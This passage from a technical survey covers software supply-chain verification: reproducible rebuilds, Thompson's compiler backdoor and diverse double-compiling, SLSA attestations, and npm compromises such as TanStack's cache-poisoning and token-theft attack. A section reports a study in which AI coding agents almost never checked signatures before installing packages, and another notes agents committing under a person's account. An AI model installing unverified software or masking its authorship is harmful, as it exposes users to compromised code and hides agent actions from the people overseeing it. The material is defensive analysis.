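| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

The last column is the product of the other two, and it is the one that matters to somebody checking a particular package. On npm, the chance of success is only about one in four. Even this is too high for the registry as a whole, because the sample leaves out packages with no valid link to a public repository, which made up between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry. But a better verifier than AVP could raise the rates without any change to the packages.

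Crates.io does best partly because its packages often include the hash of the commit they came from. Solarin and colleagues say finding the commit is the main obstacle overall, but this is less clear for npm. In the full npm sample, which includes packages with provenance records, 20.4% of packages failed to build or install, and 15.5% were missing source.

To find out why completed rebuilds did not match, the team looked at packages whose records named the original commit and release workflow. Two researchers analysed 48 cases by hand. A coding agent then analysed another 134 and had to test each suspected cause by correcting it and rebuilding. The agent identified 185 causes, since one artifact can have several.

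The most common cause of a mismatch, with 47 cases, was a different version of a build tool or dependency. For example, the publisher of a Python package called tidesurf had used version 3.2.3 of Cython, a tool that turns Python into C. The project didn't pin that version, so the rebuild used 3.2.6 and generated different C files. In 38 cases, the release workflow had modified the source before building, for example by changing the version number. In another 28, it had generated files that the standard build commands do not produce. These three causes make up 61% of the total, while timestamps account for only 18 cases.

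Rerunning the original workflow, a possible remedy for the second and third causes, rarely helped. The team tried it on 105 packages from Crates.io and 105 from npm, using a program that runs GitHub workflows locally. It improved the result for one Crates.io package and four npm packages. Even among packages that were otherwise easy to reproduce, about nine in ten failed to build this way.

How a package was built affected its chances of matching much more than its size, age or popularity did. Python packages made with the modern build tool hatchling often matched at L1 or L2, while those made with the old setup.py method rarely matched at all. Packages with compiled components also did badly, because their contents depend on the exact compiler and its settings.

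### Google's OSS Rebuild

Google's public *OSS Rebuild* service already does this kind of checking for the most popular packages on npm, PyPI and Crates.io. It works out a likely set of build instructions, runs them in a minimal environment, and strips out differences such as compression before comparing the result with the published file (Suozzo, 2025, *Introducing OSS Rebuild*). If they match, it publishes a signed statement with the instructions, so that anyone can repeat the build. Volunteers can write the instructions by hand when the automatic method fails.

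Solarin and colleagues compared OSS Rebuild with AVP on 600 packages, half of them covered by OSS Rebuild and half popular packages outside its coverage. AVP verified 331 (55%) and OSS Rebuild 158 (26%). They conclude that AVP verifies about twice as many, but most of the difference comes from Rust, where AVP verified 160 of 200 packages and OSS Rebuild 27. On npm, AVP verified 82 of 200 and OSS Rebuild 80. OSS Rebuild did better on the npm packages it covers, because its instructions can reproduce bundled JavaScript and AVP's standard command cannot.

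The team was comparing its own program with OSS Rebuild, which somebody else made, and notes that it may have missed settings that would have helped OSS Rebuild. The more useful result may be that neither program could verify 39% of the 600 widely used packages.

### Byte identity on PyPI

In July 2026, Dietrich and White rebuilt 10,449 PyPI releases with OSS Rebuild and with Macaron, a tool from Oracle. They took up to five recent releases of each of 2,130 popular packages, leaving out any with compiled components.

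| Result | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a wheel | 7,106 of 10,449 releases (68.0%) | 5,908 of 10,449 releases (56.5%) |
| Wheel identical to the published one, byte for byte | 1,092 of 7,106 rebuilds (15.4%) | 1,131 of 5,908 rebuilds (19.1%) |
| Confirmed to use the same Python source as the published wheel | 5,960 of 7,106 rebuilds (83.9%) | 5,541 of 5,908 rebuilds (93.8%) |
| Wheel equivalent to the published one | 3,588 of 5,960 same-source rebuilds (60.2%) | 4,374 of 5,541 same-source rebuilds (78.9%) |

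Many of the failures to produce a wheel were unrelated to the quality of the package. Macaron could not identify a repository for 1,400 releases, or 41.9% of its 3,343 failures. OSS Rebuild failed on 343 releases because of how their names were written. For Pygments, for example, it looked for a folder whose name began with a capital P, but the folder name in the wheel began with a lowercase p.

The last row comes from daleq4py, a program that Dietrich and White wrote to recognise harmless differences. It turns each wheel into a list of facts, such as the hash of every file and the name of the build tool. Rules then remove or standardise facts that should not affect behaviour, after which the two lists must be identical. One rule ignores the build tool's version if the tool is on a trusted list. Another allows for a recent change in where wheels store their licence files. For Python code,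 the program ignores only comments and layout.

The program's rules are stricter about dependencies than the L3 exceptions appear to be. They standardise how a dependency is written but do not remove it, so an added dependency would still show up as a difference. The program also records which rule removed which fact, so a person can check how it reached its result.

The jump from 15.4% to 60.2% overstates the gain because the two percentages have different denominators. Of all rebuilds that produced a wheel, 50% were equivalent for Macaron and 74% for OSS Rebuild. Of all 10,449 releases, 34% had an equivalent rebuild with Macaron and 42% with OSS Rebuild, while about 11% had a byte-identical one, whichever tool was used. The rules still more than triple the number of releases a verifier can accept and leave far fewer mismatches for people to review.

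This relies on the rules being right. Dietrich and White designed them to accept only wheels that behave identically, but checked this by careful review rather than machine-checked proof. A rule that removed too much could let a malicious change through unnoticed, whereas a missing rule only causes another false alarm.

### Debian and Nix

Verification works much better where one organisation controls the builds. Debian, a Linux distribution, builds most of its packages on its own machines and records each package's build environment in a .buildinfo file. Its rebuilders use that file to recreate the environment, so they don't have to guess the tool versions as AVP does.

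In May 2026, 23,731 architecture-independent packages in forky, Debian's next release, reproduced successfully and 414 failed, a success rate of 98.29%, according to It's FOSS. Levsen reported the same month that the rate was 97.2% for packages compiled for ordinary PC processors and lowest, at 91.1%, for those compiled for a type of IBM processor. These rates count byte-for-byte matches, so they should be compared with the 15.4% and 19.1% of rebuilds on PyPI.

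Since 9 May 2026, Debian's software has also used the results to block new packages that do not reproduce, and existing packages that no longer do, from entering the next release. Maintainers can ask for exceptions (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Debian also runs a separate stress test that deliberately varies the build conditions to expose weaknesses. Gevers considers the plain rebuild the test that matters to users, because it checks the files they install.

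Some of Debian's smaller collections have lower rates. About 83% of security updates for its current stable release reproduced, though only 15 to 17 source packages failed. Levsen calls full reproducibility a political decision, not a technical one, since Debian could refuse packages that don't reproduce.

Nix, a package manager with a collection of more than 80,000 packages, fixes the build environment in advance. Each package has a recipe, identified by a hash, that specifies the exact software to use for the build. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) cites an earlier study that found more than 90% of the collection to be reproducible.

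Their own system, Lila, lets many people share the work of checking. After each build, a volunteer's computer signs a statement containing the hashes of the recipe and the result, and sends it to a common database. The database shows when two people build the same recipe and get different results. Lila had gathered more than 150,000 reports by the time of the paper, though it still depends on one central server to collect them. Having several builders matters because a single verifier can be compromised too. Levsen, who runs Debian's rebuilds, asked the audience at the talk whether they wanted to put all their trust in one person.

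Even a well-kept archive becomes harder to rebuild over time. F-Droid distributes open-source Android apps and checks at publication whether each one reproduces. A study summarised by Reproducible Builds retested 18,904 app versions that had passed this check between 2018 and 2026. Of these, 83% still built, and 94% of those builds were still identical, so about 78% of the original matches could be repeated. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failed builds. An investigator who suspects latent corruption two years after a release may therefore no longer be able to rebuild it. Rebuilding at publication and keeping the result on file avoids this problem.

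### What a match does not prove

A match shows that the artifact came from the source, but not that the source was good. Levsen points out that insecure software remains insecure when it builds reproducibly, and Méndez Veiga and Hänggi warn against treating rebuilds as a replacement for auditing the source.

Suppose an agent changes the manifest of notes-api to require a version of Fastify with a known security hole. The publisher's build and the verifier's build both copy that line into the package, so the files are identical and the check passes. The check would also pass if the agent had invented a package name, since packing the files does not require the dependency to exist.

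Pinning build tools to exact versions can make damage harder to detect by rebuilding. Pinning is the usual advice, and the tidesurf mismatch arose because the project did not pin its version of Cython. But if an agent pins a compromised version, every rebuild will fetch that version and reproduce the damage. Without the pin, a later rebuild might fetch a clean version, and the mismatch could lead somebody to the problem. Pinning is still good advice because it prevents so many false alarms, but it makes the choice of version more important.

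The build tool is a risk even for packages that contain only Python code and need no compiling. Cannon points out that a compromised tool could insert malicious code while it assembles the wheel. A rebuild detects this only if the verifier uses a clean copy of the tool.

### The compromised compiler

The classic version of this problem involves compilers, which turn source code into something a computer can run. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how a compiler could insert a backdoor that appears in no source code.

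The attack relies on the fact that the C compiler is itself written in C, so an older copy of the compiler has to build each new version. Something can therefore survive in the compiled copy after it has been removed from the source. Thompson gives a harmless example. Programmers write \v for a special character called a vertical tab, whose code number is 11. To add \v to the compiler, somebody first has to write the number 11 in its source and compile it. They can then replace the 11 in the source with \v, because the compiled copy already converts \v to 11, and each new compiler it builds will do the same.

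Thompson did the same with malicious code. He first made the compiler recognise the source of the Unix login program and add a secret password when compiling it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he also made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both pieces of malicious code into the new compiler. After compiling this version once, he could delete all traces from the source. The compiled copy would keep putting the malicious code back every time somebody used it to rebuild the compiler.

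Wheeler (2010) recounts in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, which never discovered it. An ordinary rebuild would not have revealed it, because if the publisher and the verifier both use the infected compiler, they get the same infected login program and the two files match at L1.

Thompson concluded that nobody can trust code they did not entirely write themselves. Wheeler replies that a second compiler, even an imperfect one, is enough to detect the attack. He calls the method diverse double-compiling and credits the original idea to a 1998 post by Henry Spencer.

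Let A be the compiled copy of the suspect compiler, s its source code, and T a different compiler that the verifier trusts. Write c(s, X) for the result of compiling s with compiler X. The method has three steps:

1. Compile s with A and check that c(s, A) = A. This confirms that the compiler can reproduce itself under the chosen settings. An infected compiler can pass this step, so it serves only as a control.
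2. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, B = c(s, T). B will usually have different bytes from A, because T translates code in its own way. But it should behave as the source s specifies.
3. Compile s again, this time with B, and check whether c(s, B) = A.

If A contains no hidden code, then A and B behave the same way, because both are translations of s. Given the same source to compile, they should produce the same bytes, so the final result is identical to A. If A contains hidden code that is not in s, nothing in s would cause T to put that code into B, or B to put it into the final result, so the result is clean and differs from A.

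The trusted compiler can be slow and can even contain malicious code, as long as that code does not affect the test. To go undetected, an attacker would have to infect both compilers in a coordinated way, and the verifier can make that harder by choosing a trusted compiler with a different origin. A compiler that builds differently each time would fail the control step, so the method needs reproducible builds.

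Wheeler's later dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), gives a formal proof and extends the method to compilers built by a different compiler. In that case, the verifier first compiles the parent compiler's source with T. The dissertation demonstrates the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted small Lisp compiler.

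A match shows only that A corresponds to s. If the backdoor is written openly in s, both compilers will translate it faithfully. The method also covers only one compiler at a time. To rule out the attack completely, a verifier would also have to consider the operating system and other tools.

For ordinary packages, the verifier can apply the same idea with less work by rebuilding with a different version of the build tool. The bytes will then differ for harmless reasons, so the verifier needs equivalence rules to compare the results. Dietrich and White see this kind of comparison as an advantage of daleq4py, because if wheels built with different tools match, the verifier doesn't have to trust the exact tool the publisher used.

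### Rebuilds and the four test cases

A rebuild does not detect a wrong source, because a flawed version of Fastify in the manifest produces a perfect match.

A rebuild is the most direct check for a wrong build, provided the verifier does not share the poisoned cache. In the TanStack attack, the malicious code entered through the release process, so a clean build of the same commits would have differed from the published packages. That mismatch might not have prompted action, though, because almost half of AVP's completed npm rebuilds failed to match. One more would stand out only if earlier releases of the same package had matched, and Debian's rule about packages that stop reproducing uses this kind of history. The TanStack attackers also finished publishing within minutes, and a rebuild cannot start until there is an artifact to compare, so it protects early users only if the registry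 or their installer waits for the result.

A wrong release should also cause a mismatch. A rebuild of Axios from its repository would lack the dependency that the attacker added to the published manifest. The verifier must compare the dependency lists to catch this, so the exceptions at L3 matter. An archive left over from an agent's earlier experiment would normally fail the comparison too. Suozzo explains that OSS Rebuild does not sign a statement for a package containing code that is absent from the public repository. But many legitimate packages also lack a statement because the service has failed to rebuild them, so users cannot treat a missing statement as a warning.

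Rebuilding does not help with a wrong record such as the false police tip. The exception is a record that a program calculates from other data, such as a monthly total, which somebody can recalculate. But if one of the underlying entries is wrong, the new total will be wrong by the same amount.

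## Signed records of where an artifact came from

To rebuild a package, an outsider has to work out which commit, tools and settings its publisher used. A provenance attestation supplies some of this information with the package, in a statement that the build system signs at build time. Users can check the statement quickly without rebuilding the package, but they have to trust the build system.

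### The fields of an attestation

Suppose the owners of notes-api release version 1.4.0 through GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running builds and other automated jobs. The release steps are in a workflow file in the repository called release.yml. When the workflow publishes the package, npm attaches an attestation with these main fields.

| Field | Content for notes-api 1.4.0 | What a user compares it with |
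|---|---|---|
| Artifact hash | The package's name and version, with a hash of the published archive | The hash of the downloaded file |
| Source commit | The repository's address and the commit the build started from | The project's real repository |
| Workflow | release.yml on the main branch | The workflow that normally makes the project's releases |
| Builder | A machine run by GitHub | The build service the project normally uses |
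| Run | A link to this particular run of the workflow | The run's log and outcome |

The build workflow, not a person, signs this attestation. While the workflow runs, it can ask GitHub for an identity token, a short-lived digital pass that identifies the repository and the workflow. Sigstore, a public signing service, accepts the token as proof of identity and issues a certificate that lasts a few minutes. The build uses the certificate to sign the attestation, and a copy goes into a public log.

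npm accepts the same kind of token as permission to publish, a feature called trusted publishing. The owners tell npm which repository and workflow file may publish a package, and npm exchanges the token for a credential that expires within minutes, as Zorz (2026) explains in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*. This removes the need for long-lived publishing passwords, which attackers could steal and use months later. But anyone who gets hold of the token while it is valid can both publish a package and sign its attestation.

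The command npm audit signatures checks that the signatures are genuine and belong to the installed packages, but it can't check whether example/notes-api is the repository the user intended. For that, the user needs a list of expected repositories, workflows and builders from a source other than the new attestation, such as earlier releases. Without such a list, a lookalike package with a valid attestation from the impostor's own repository would pass verification.

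### What the SLSA levels require

SLSA grades the system that made the attestation. SLSA's *Build*, a page of the current specification, sets out three levels above zero.

| Level | Requirement | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Build Level 1 | Provenance that shows how the publisher built the package | Preventing mistakes, documenting the build |
| Build Level 2 | A hosted build platform generates signed provenance | Preventing tampering after the build |
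| Build Level 3 | The build platform is also hardened | Preventing tampering during the build |

Level 2 ties a package to a repository and a build system. It works well against an attacker who registers an impostor package, because the attacker cannot produce an attestation from the real repository. But Level 2 allows builds on the same platform to affect one another and build steps to reach the credentials that sign the attestation.

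At SLSA Level 3, one build must not be able to put false entries in a cache that another build uses, or leave anything behind that influences a later build. No build may have access to the platform's secrets, including the signing key. According to SLSA, this shifts the user's trust to the platform from the developers who can influence the build, all of whom the user has to trust at Level 2. Projects on GitHub currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so their users also have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

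The Build levels don't cover how the code got into the repository. Version 1.2 of the standard added a Source Track, which records whether the branch's protection rules were active, whether a change met the review requirements, and which identities took part. Level 2 of this track covers a commit's history and provenance, and Level 3 covers continuous enforcement of technical controls, according to SLSA. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to each change. A company could require both source and build records before accepting a package, and an attacker with access to the repository would then also have to get past the repository's review rules.

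### The TanStack compromise

The 84 malicious versions of TanStack packages published on 11 May 2026 all had valid attestations. traeai's *Postmortem*, a copy of TanStack's own account, gives the times in UTC.

The attackers opened a pull request from their own copy of the repository. One of TanStack's automatic jobs ran the pull request's code with access to the project's build cache, and at 11:29 the job saved a poisoned entry. Two minutes later the attackers reset the pull request so that it showed no changed files, and closed it. The entry stayed in the cache for almost eight hours, until a maintainer merged an unrelated fix at 19:15, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the entry as it would any other. Malicious code in the entry then took the identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. The first batch of packages appeared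 at 19:20, and a second came at 19:26 from another release run that had loaded the same entry.

The attackers used TanStack's legitimate publishing permission and left the release workflow unmodified, according to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the official security advisory. The attestations therefore accurately listed the expected repository, workflow and main branch, and a machine run by GitHub. SLSA calls them indistinguishable from those on legitimate packages. A user who compared the hash, repository, workflow and builder with the expected values would have accepted all 84.

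The malware stole passwords and keys from computers that installed it, and used them to publish infected versions of other packages. By 12 May it had reached at least 169 packages (NewMaxx, *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, 2026). Companies downstream took longer to work out the effects. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says an investigation that ended on 27 May found that the intruders had reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' systems. In September, the security company CrowdSec reported that somebody had used a GitHub token linked to the attack to copy about 170 private repositories from a former employee's account (The Hacker News, *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub*, 2026).

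### The dispute over Level 3

The SLSA project said that the signatures on the TanStack attestations were valid but that npm's built-in provenance reaches only SLSA Build Level 2. It was replying to several reports that described the attestations as valid at Level 3. That would have been a serious failure of the standard, since Level 3 is supposed to prevent tampering during a build.

SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but TanStack's account supports SLSA's position here. One job poisoned a cache that another job used, and code inside the build reached the token that controls signing. Both break the rules for Level 3. The signature on an attestation cannot prove that a build met Level 3, because the level depends on how the platform works.

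SLSA also claims that a Level 3 platform would have blocked this route. This is true almost by definition, since a platform that allows cache poisoning is not at Level 3. TanStack's account gives the claim some independent support. TanStack lists three weaknesses and judges that the attack needed all of them, so isolating the cache would have been enough to stop it.

It would not have fixed the original mistake of running a stranger's code with the project's privileges. SLSA acknowledges that this is outside its scope and that attackers can exploit the same mistake in other ways, such as stealing publishing credentials. It is also unclear how much GitHub's usual path to Level 3 would have helped. The cache belongs to the whole repository, so a shared release workflow that still loaded it would presumably have loaded the poisoned entry too. Projects that want the protection have to check that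 their builds are really isolated.

*Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) describes how GitHub has since responded to this and similar attacks. One change to the platform makes the cache read-only for jobs with untrusted triggers, according to InfoQ (2026), so a stranger's pull request should no longer be able to poison it. TanStack switched off all its GitHub Actions caches and replaced the trigger that had let the pull request in (heise online's *After cyberattacks*).

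### The failed runs

Both runs that published malicious packages failed. The malware had broken TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step, but by then the malicious code could publish without it. A run that fails its tests and still publishes 42 packages is plainly suspicious, but nobody at TanStack saw it because the project had no alerts on its own releases.

An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50. TanStack says this was 20 minutes after publication, but its own timeline shows about 30 minutes after the first batch and 24 after the second. TanStack thinks it was lucky, because the attack could have gone unnoticed for hours longer if the attackers had not broken the tests.

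SLSA points out that standard tools for verifying attestations don't check a run's outcome. The attestations couldn't have included the outcome either, because npm received each batch before its run finished, the first by eight seconds and the second by six. A check at publication would have found the run still in progress, so npm or the user's installer would have to wait for it to end.

According to SLSA, an alert on packages from failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes and could have cut the exposure by hours. Detection within minutes is plausible, but an outside report came within half an hour anyway, so the alert would have saved hours only if npm had also removed the files sooner. TanStack began deprecating the versions at about 21:00 but could not delete most of them, because npm does not let owners withdraw a package that other packages depend on.

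Later in May, npm introduced staged publishing, which holds a release in a queue until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication (The Hacker News' *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks* (2026)). If a project requires this step, an attacker with a stolen identity token should only be able to add a package to the queue. The maintainer still has to notice that something is wrong with it. At TanStack, an unexpected request to approve 42 packages would probably have alerted the maintainer.

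### Other attacks with valid attestations

In August 2026, attackers published ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen, a tool that generates JavaScript code. As with the malicious TanStack packages, all of them had valid provenance attestations (Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026)). Two cases from the following months involve different failures.

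On 9 September, somebody used a maintainer's account for 105 minutes to release a malicious version of dforge-mcp, a package that provides tools to AI agents. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the investigation by the security company CloudSEK. The attacker, who could already push commits to the main branch, changed the release workflow so that any push would start it. They changed it again 14 minutes later so that it could publish without human involvement. The malicious version was the latest one on npm for about 36 minutes.

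Here the build correctly processed a malicious commit, whereas at TanStack the commits were harmless and the build was poisoned. The attestation accurately identified the malicious commit. Because this is a case of wrong source, Level 3 isolation would have made no difference, and a rebuild would have matched. npm's new restrictions on install scripts would not have stopped the malicious code either, because it ran when somebody started the program, not during installation.

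A source record could have helped if the project had required a second person's approval and users had insisted on proof of that approval. CloudSEK recommends the simpler precaution of raising an alert whenever someone changes what triggers a release workflow. In this case, the alert would have come 14 minutes before the workflow could publish.

In the October case, Bloom Security, a company that studies AI agents' use of software, found that npm's trusted publishing identified a repository only by its name. If the owners renamed, moved or deleted the repository, the old name could become available, and a stranger could register it, add a workflow file with the right filename and publish the package. That version would have a valid attestation from the stranger's repository. According to Zorz, Bloom tested the whole attack on its own packages and counted more than 1,500 others that were exposed.

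Someone else can take over a repository's old address, which undermines the comparison that users are supposed to make. Suppose the owners of notes-api move it to a new organisation and somebody registers the old address. A user whose list still has the old address would see the repository they expect. GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number, which it keeps after a move, and a new repository at the old address would get a different number. The identity token contains this number, but npm was not checking it.

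Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. npm now ties a publishing permission to the permanent identity the first time the permission is used successfully, and unused permissions expire after 48 hours. GitHub's statement does not make clear whether the change also protects permissions that were already in use. Bloom knows of no real attack that exploited the flaw.

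### Whether AI assistants check signed records

A valid attestation helps only if someone or something checks it. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, tested whether agents check attestations when they install software. Shan pre-registered the study, depositing the full plan, including the main statistical test, before running any trials.

Shan used six research projects, three from high-performance computing and three from quantum computing, chosen by a random draw with fixed screening rules. Each project came in nine versions:

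- an unmodified copy
- a copy with a software bill of materials
- a copy with a signed release
- a copy with a provenance attestation
- a copy with a file declaring the project's official channels
- a copy with all four of these signals
- a copy with a release signature from the wrong person
- a copy with an attestation from the wrong person
- a copy whose own descriptive files contradicted one another

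In each trial, an agent received one copy in a sealed container and was asked to install it. Shan ran the agents in two harnesses, the programs that pass a model's commands to the computer. One harness required approval before each command, which a script always gave, and the other did not. The container logged the files the agent opened and the commands it ran, so the results don't depend on the agent's own report.

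| Model | Trials | Opened a signal before deciding whether to install | Ran a verification command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 360 | 9 | 0 |
| *Main study* | *1,920* | *9 (0.5%)* | *0* |
| Claude Fable 5 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72 | 1 | 0 |

The last three rows show supplementary tests of more capable models, which Shan ran only on the unmodified copies and the copies with all four signals. The Fable 5 trials stopped early because the study reached its $100 spending limit. Fable 5 cost about $1.00 a trial, ten times as much as Sonnet 5, and opened nothing.

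Agents opened attestations in only 4 of 192 trials, slightly more often than the other signals. Putting all four signals in one copy did not help. Asking for approval did not help either, since agents opened a signal in 3 of 960 trials with approval and 6 of 960 without. No agent ran a verification command, so none could have discovered that a signature came from the wrong person.

Agents opened a signal in only 8 of the 1,344 trials where Shan had added one. This figure is more useful than the registered test, which found no effect of having a signal present (p = 0.50). The unmodified copies had no added signals to open, so their score of zero was almost automatic.

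Several limitations restrict how widely the result applies. Shan worked alone, with harnesses built for the study and one fixed prompt in each, and two of the six projects account for all nine openings. The agents had no network access, so they could not search Sigstore's public log, and most of their installation commands failed because they could not download dependencies. The Qwen model made up most of the trials and finished in about two steps on average, which is hardly enough to look around a repository. Nobody asked the agents to verify anything, and the study did not include people, who may skip these checks just as often. The study still shows fairly convincingly that, at least in this setting, these agents do not check signatures on their own initiative.

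Shan concludes that the harness should check attestations before every installation. This seems right, although the study did not test such a harness. A fixed program can verify an attestation the same way every time, whatever model is in use. The number of installations also makes manual checks unrealistic. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting their dependencies (Adebayo, 2026, *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*). Bloom sells security to companies, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but even a tenth as many packages would be too many for most people to inspect.

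An automatic check would still have accepted the malicious packages from TanStack and dforge-mcp. It would need further rules, such as requiring a successful release run or a recorded review of the commit. Few organisations could check all of this for every dependency. SLSA suggests that a trusted verifier run these checks once and publish a signed summary for others to check instead.

### What a record can show about an agent's commit

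An attestation identifies a commit but not who or what wrote it. Git, the program that stores the commit, accepts any name and email address in the author field. The TanStack attackers entered "claude" as the author of their malicious commit, with an invented GitHub address that had nothing to do with Anthropic's model. Anyone who relied on author names to find AI-written code would have wrongly attributed the commit to Claude.

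Signing the commit is stronger, because it shows that the author had a particular key. But an agent on a developer's computer often works with the developer's account and keys. Suppose an agent at notes-api changes the version of Fastify under the account of a maintainer, Alice. The commit has her name and a valid signature from her key, GitHub's logs show her account, and the build attestation links the package to that commit. All of these records are genuine, but none shows that an agent made the change.

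The Source Track has the same problem because it records the identities that took part. If Alice's colleague Bob approves the change, the record shows that two people agreed to it, even though Bob may be the only one who read it. If a second agent approved it through Bob's account, the record would look the same even though nobody had read the change.

The simplest remedy is to give each agent its own account, with fewer permissions than a person's. The hosting service itself then records the agent's identity, and the owners can withdraw its access without locking out Alice. Some hosted agents already open pull requests this way. At a project with trusted publishing, limiting which branches an agent can push to is also important. In the dforge-mcp case, anyone who could push to the main branch could in effect publish.

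Conventions also exist for labelling AI-written code within the repository. Linux kernel developers ask contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line that identifies the tool and model. They do not allow an agent to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which a person uses to take legal responsibility for a contribution. Agent Trace, a draft format published by the code-editor company Cursor in January 2026, can mark individual lines as written by a person or a model and link them to the conversation that produced them.

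These labels would help an investigator find out what an agent had read before it made a mistake. But they are declarations, and an attacker can omit or forge them. A more reliable record would follow the principle of Build Level 3. The system that runs the agent would use a key the agent could not reach to sign a statement of which agent made the commit, which model it used and who assigned the task. The statement would not show why the agent made the change, but the investigator could use it to find the right transcript.

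### Attestations in the four test cases

An attestation does not detect flaws in the source code. If an agent commits a flawed version of Fastify and the workflow builds that commit, every comparison succeeds. Once somebody finds the flaw, the owners can use the record to trace which releases came from the bad commit. A source record might also show that nobody reviewed the change, as is common with agents' pull requests. A recorded review is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the reviewer may not have known about the flaw.

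Protection against a wrong build depends on the platform. At Level 2, a build with a poisoned cache produces a valid attestation, as happened at TanStack. A platform that really meets Level 3 prevents that kind of poisoning, but not every fault in a build. If the workflow downloads a compromised compiler, an isolated build will still use it and produce a valid attestation. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* describes attestations as "only as trustworthy as the workflow that generates them". Rebuilding the package on separate machines, if possible, is the better check here.

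Attestations are most useful against a wrong release, such as the one at Axios. Someone who uploads a file by hand, even from a maintainer's account, cannot produce an attestation from the project's release workflow, so an installer that requires one would reject the package. It would also reject an archive from an earlier experiment that an agent uploaded by hand. But if the agent leaves the archive in a folder where the release workflow picks it up, the workflow will publish it with a valid attestation.

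A missing attestation is a warning sign only when the package's earlier releases had one, as with a release of the coding agent Cline that lacked provenance. Many packages don't normally have attestations. In a set of 30 research projects that Shan had previously checked by hand, only one did.

Build provenance does not apply to a wrong record in a database, but the database could require a signature on each write to show who or what made it. If the false tip to the Philadelphia police had been signed, they might have traced it to Anthropic before October, but the signature would not have shown that the tip was false.

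## Comparing an artifact with an earlier or expected version

Artifact diffing means comparing a finished file with a reference copy, called the baseline, and listing every difference. This list, called a diff, shows what has changed in a release, which rebuilding and attestations do not show.

The result of a comparison depends on the baseline. Suppose an attacker takes over a maintainer's account at notes-api and publishes version 1.4.1 with an extra dependency. A diff against version 1.4.0 contains that dependency and all the legitimate changes since then. A diff against the repository leaves out the legitimate changes, but it may include many harmless files that the build generated. The owners can also write a list of allowed changes beforehand and use that as the baseline. If the list allows a small release to change code but not dependencies, a program can reject 1.4.1 without asking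 anyone.

The strictest such list allows no changes. The user pins one approved version and refuses every other until somebody approves it. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of updates to the tools that AI agents use, points out that pinning holds back ordinary maintenance as well as attacks.

### Bytes, files, fields and behaviour

A comparison can work at four levels. Comparing bytes, usually with a hash, shows only whether the two versions are identical. Unpacking the archive and comparing the files inside shows which ones are new, missing or changed. A program can then parse a changed file and compare its structure instead of its text, so that two copies of package.json with the same fields in a different order are equal, and a new install script appears as one added field. Finally, a tester can run both versions and compare what they do. Solarin and colleagues' levels for rebuilds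 are similar, but are meant for deciding whether a match is close enough to accept.

The free tool diffoscope automates much of this comparison. According to Debian's *diffoscope* manual page, it unpacks archives recursively and turns binary formats into more readable text. A Debian package, for example, is an archive that contains a second, compressed archive, which contains the program. diffoscope opens both layers, pairs up the files and converts the compiled program to text. The reader can then see which part of which file differs, whereas comparing hashes would show only that the packages differ.

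*Preflight* (2026) describes a system that compares behaviour. It runs a package the way a particular application uses it, and records the network addresses it contacts, the files it writes, the programs it starts and similar actions. The comparison is a subtraction of sets:

Δ_A(P_v, P_b) = F(P_v, A) \ F(P_b, A)

F(P, A) is the set of actions observed when application A uses package P. Subtracting F(P_b, A) from F(P_v, A), where P_b is the baseline and P_v the new version, leaves the actions observed only with the new version. *Preflight* treats a change in behaviour as a better signal than the behaviour itself because many harmless packages contact servers and start programs. If the version of Fastify in notes-api has never contacted an outside server and the new one does, the address appears in the result. The result leaves out actions that only the baseline performed, so it may not reveal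 that a new version has stopped checking passwords. It also misses malicious code that stays inactive during the test.

The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. *Beyond Prompt Injection* tested a rule that accepts an update only if its files are similar enough to the old ones. With a loose limit, all 40 legitimate updates passed, but so did two of the three malicious ones. A limit tight enough to block all three also blocked 22 of the legitimate updates, including every one that added a function.

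### cline@2.3.0

On 17 February 2026, an unauthorised person published version 2.3.0 of the coding agent Cline on npm. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) compared this release with the previous one, 2.2.3, and found that only package.json differed. The file had a new version number and one new line, an install script that put OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's computer. The program itself was byte-identical to the one in 2.2.3, so any test of it would have given the same results.

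Cline gives the times of publication and repair, and OSV's official advisory, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), adds the time of withdrawal. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the first alert came from StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm releases.

| Time on 17 February (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:26 | Somebody publishes version 2.3.0 |
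| 11:40 | StepSecurity's monitoring system flags it |
| 19:23 | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |
| 19:30 | Cline deprecates version 2.3.0 |

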